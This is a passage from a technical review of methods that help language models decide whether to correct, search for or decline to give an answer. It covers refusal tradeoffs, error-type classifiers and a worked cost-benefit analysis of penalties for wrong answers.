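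The final answers show the same pattern. Across four sets of maths and common-sense questions, 747 of Qwen's drafts were wrong. After reflection, the model corrected 82 of them, declined to answer 210 and left 455 wrong. It also changed 22 of its 2,454 right drafts to wrong answers and declined to answer another 33. This was a clear improvement on submitting every draft, with 27 more right answers and 270 fewer wrong ones, but the model removed far more wrong answers by declining than by correcting them.

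Whether REIN is the best choice depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. S²R, which trains models to check and correct their own work without refusing to answer, got 74.1 percent of the same questions right and 25.9 percent wrong. REIN got 71.5 percent right and 18.9 percent wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a refusal 0, REIN scores higher only when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.37 points. The researchers accept that never refusing is better where wrong answers carry no penalty.

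These results are weak evidence about missing facts, because success on the maths problems depends mostly on calculation, and 16 failures may only mean that a problem is hard. In the paper's example of suitable abstention, the model declines a puzzle about a three-digit number because it would have to try too many possibilities. The puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it, so more computation could help, which isn't true of the question about the surveyor's birthplace.

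### Choosing between memory, search and refusal

Systems that can search have more remedies to choose from. *KbSD* (Feng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) sorts training questions by whether the model usually answers them correctly from memory and whether the retrieved documents are good enough.

| | Good documents | Poor documents |
|---|---|---|
| Model usually right from memory | Combine both sources | Trust memory |
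| Model usually wrong from memory | Rely on the documents | Decline |

During training, one copy of the model receives hints, including the right category, and reasons towards a suitable reply. A second copy learns to imitate the first without the hints. Feng and colleagues report better accuracy and fewer hallucinations than earlier methods, with the largest gains in the categories where the model learns least from a simple reward for the final outcome.

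However, their choice of training questions leaves an important gap. Among the questions the model usually gets wrong, they keep only those on which its answers vary. This makes the categories cleaner, but it removes errors that the model repeats consistently. Confidence checks already miss those errors, so a system most needs another way to decide in these cases.

Other recent methods address only part of the choice, such as whether to search. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without search, which, unlike page views, tests whether the model knows the particular fact. In one case, a model with a search tool said it wasn't familiar with the album *Donker Mag* and looked it up, but without the tool it correctly named the band, Die Antwoord. The method uses the answer given without search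 as the training target, so that the model learns not to search for what it already knows.

*MetaRAG* (2026) repeats the check after every search. It tests whether the model is confident that it can now answer and compares this with the model's next action, to catch both needless searches and premature answers. *BAPO* (2026) addresses refusal, because search agents trained with reinforcement learning almost never answer "I don't know."

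### How well the error types can be told apart

Simhi and colleagues tested only the diagnosis. They trained a linear classifier on a model's activations at the last token of its answer to sort three cases: correct answers, errors despite knowledge and errors from ignorance. Each class had up to 1,000 examples, with 30 percent reserved for testing. On TriviaQA, the classifier's accuracy was about 50 percent after the milder openings and 60 to 70 percent after the false examples, compared with 33 percent for guessing. When only the two kinds of error had to be separated, accuracy was close to 80 percent at best, again after the false examples.

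Ordinary requests look more like the milder openings, so the lower figures are probably the better guide. A developer would also have to train a classifier for each model, because different models make different errors. Among questions that two models both knew how to answer, the ones they got wrong overlapped by only 10 to 36 percent. However, a classifier could use the activations at the end of the question to predict many of the errors a model would make despite knowing the answer, so a system could choose a remedy before the model writes anything.

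A simpler signal is whether the model expresses uncertainty. Kim and colleagues labelled 36 percent of errors as persistent and confident because the model never gave the right answer or expressed uncertainty across different wordings and settings. That share fell to 4 percent when they added an instruction that invited "I don't know", because the model then expressed doubt at least once for many more of the errors. But methods based on uncertainty missed half of the errors that remained.

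### When choosing is worthwhile

An invented example shows how accurate a system needs to be. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 80 from ignorance and 20 despite knowledge, and a classifier identifies each kind correctly 70 percent of the time. The system tries to recover an answer when the classifier reports an error despite knowledge and declines to answer otherwise. Recovery fixes 50 percent of errors despite knowledge and, through luck or mislabelling, 5 percent of errors from ignorance.

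The classifier sends 14 of the 20 errors made despite knowledge to recovery, which fixes 7 of them. It also mistakenly sends 24 of the 80 errors made from ignorance to recovery, which fixes 1.2 of them. The system declines the other 62 questions. If a correct answer is worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c, this approach and the two simpler ones compare as follows.

| | Corrected | Still wrong | Declined | Score |
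|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose for each question | 8.2 | 29.8 | 62 | 8.2 − 29.8c |
| Try recovery on all | 14 | 86 | 0 | 14 − 86c |
| Decline all | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Choosing scores highest only when c, the penalty for a wrong answer, is between about 0.10 and 0.28. Recovery succeeds on 22 percent of the questions the classifier sends to it, so answering them is worthwhile only if c is below about 0.28. It would succeed on 9 percent of the questions the system declines, so if c is below about 0.10, the system should try those too.

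Two common ways of scoring models fall outside this range. Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, so c is 0 and attempting recovery on every question scores best. The TruthRL reward sets c to 1, so declining every question scores best. A diagnosis that is right 70 percent of the time would therefore not help under either rule.

A better classifier widens the range.

| Classifier accuracy on each kind | Corrected | Still wrong | Choosing is best when c is between |
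|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 7.0 | 43.0 | never |
| 60% | 7.6 | 36.4 | 0.13 and 0.21 |
| 70% | 8.2 | 29.8 | 0.10 and 0.28 |
| 80% | 8.8 | 23.2 | 0.08 and 0.38 |
| 90% | 9.4 | 16.6 | 0.07 and 0.57 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.05 and 1.00 |

The value of matching a remedy to an error depends on both the accuracy of the diagnosis and the penalty for a wrong answer. Even a perfect classifier does not help when c is above 1, because recovery fails on half of the errors it is meant to fix. When wrong answers are heavily penalized, a system whose classifier gives probabilities could do somewhat better than the table suggests by trying recovery only on the questions where it is most likely to succeed.

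The example may assume too high a recovery rate. The uncertainty-based methods that Kim and colleagues tested corrected 29.5 percent of the detected errors that rephrasing could fix and 3.9 percent of the persistent ones. With these rates and a classifier that is right 70 percent of the time, choosing a remedy for each question is best only when c is between 0.07 and 0.15.

Whether choosing is best also depends on the mix of errors. In the experiments by Simhi and colleagues, errors despite knowledge made up about 5 to 10 percent of the two kinds combined after the truthfulness instructions, and 7 to 27 percent after the false examples. A share of 20 percent is therefore high for those small models under ordinary prompts. In stronger models, most errors may occur despite knowledge. Calderon and colleagues found that recall failures accounted for more than 70 percent of GPT-5.2's errors on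 Wikipedia facts. If the original example had 70 errors despite knowledge and 30 from ignorance, with its other figures unchanged, choosing would be best for c between about 0.38 and 0.75.

A working system must also avoid spoiling correct answers. If there are 200 correct answers alongside the 100 errors and the system mistakenly declines to give 5 percent of the correct ones, it loses 10 correct answers, more than the 8.2 it gains.

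Access to good documents could make more difference than a better classifier. At the repair rate Llama 3.3 70B reached on the chemistry questions, searching for all 100 answers in the example would correct 64 errors without diagnosis, compared with 10 corrected by a perfect classifier without search. Diagnosis would then be useful mainly for avoiding unnecessary searches and for deciding whether to answer or decline after a search fails.
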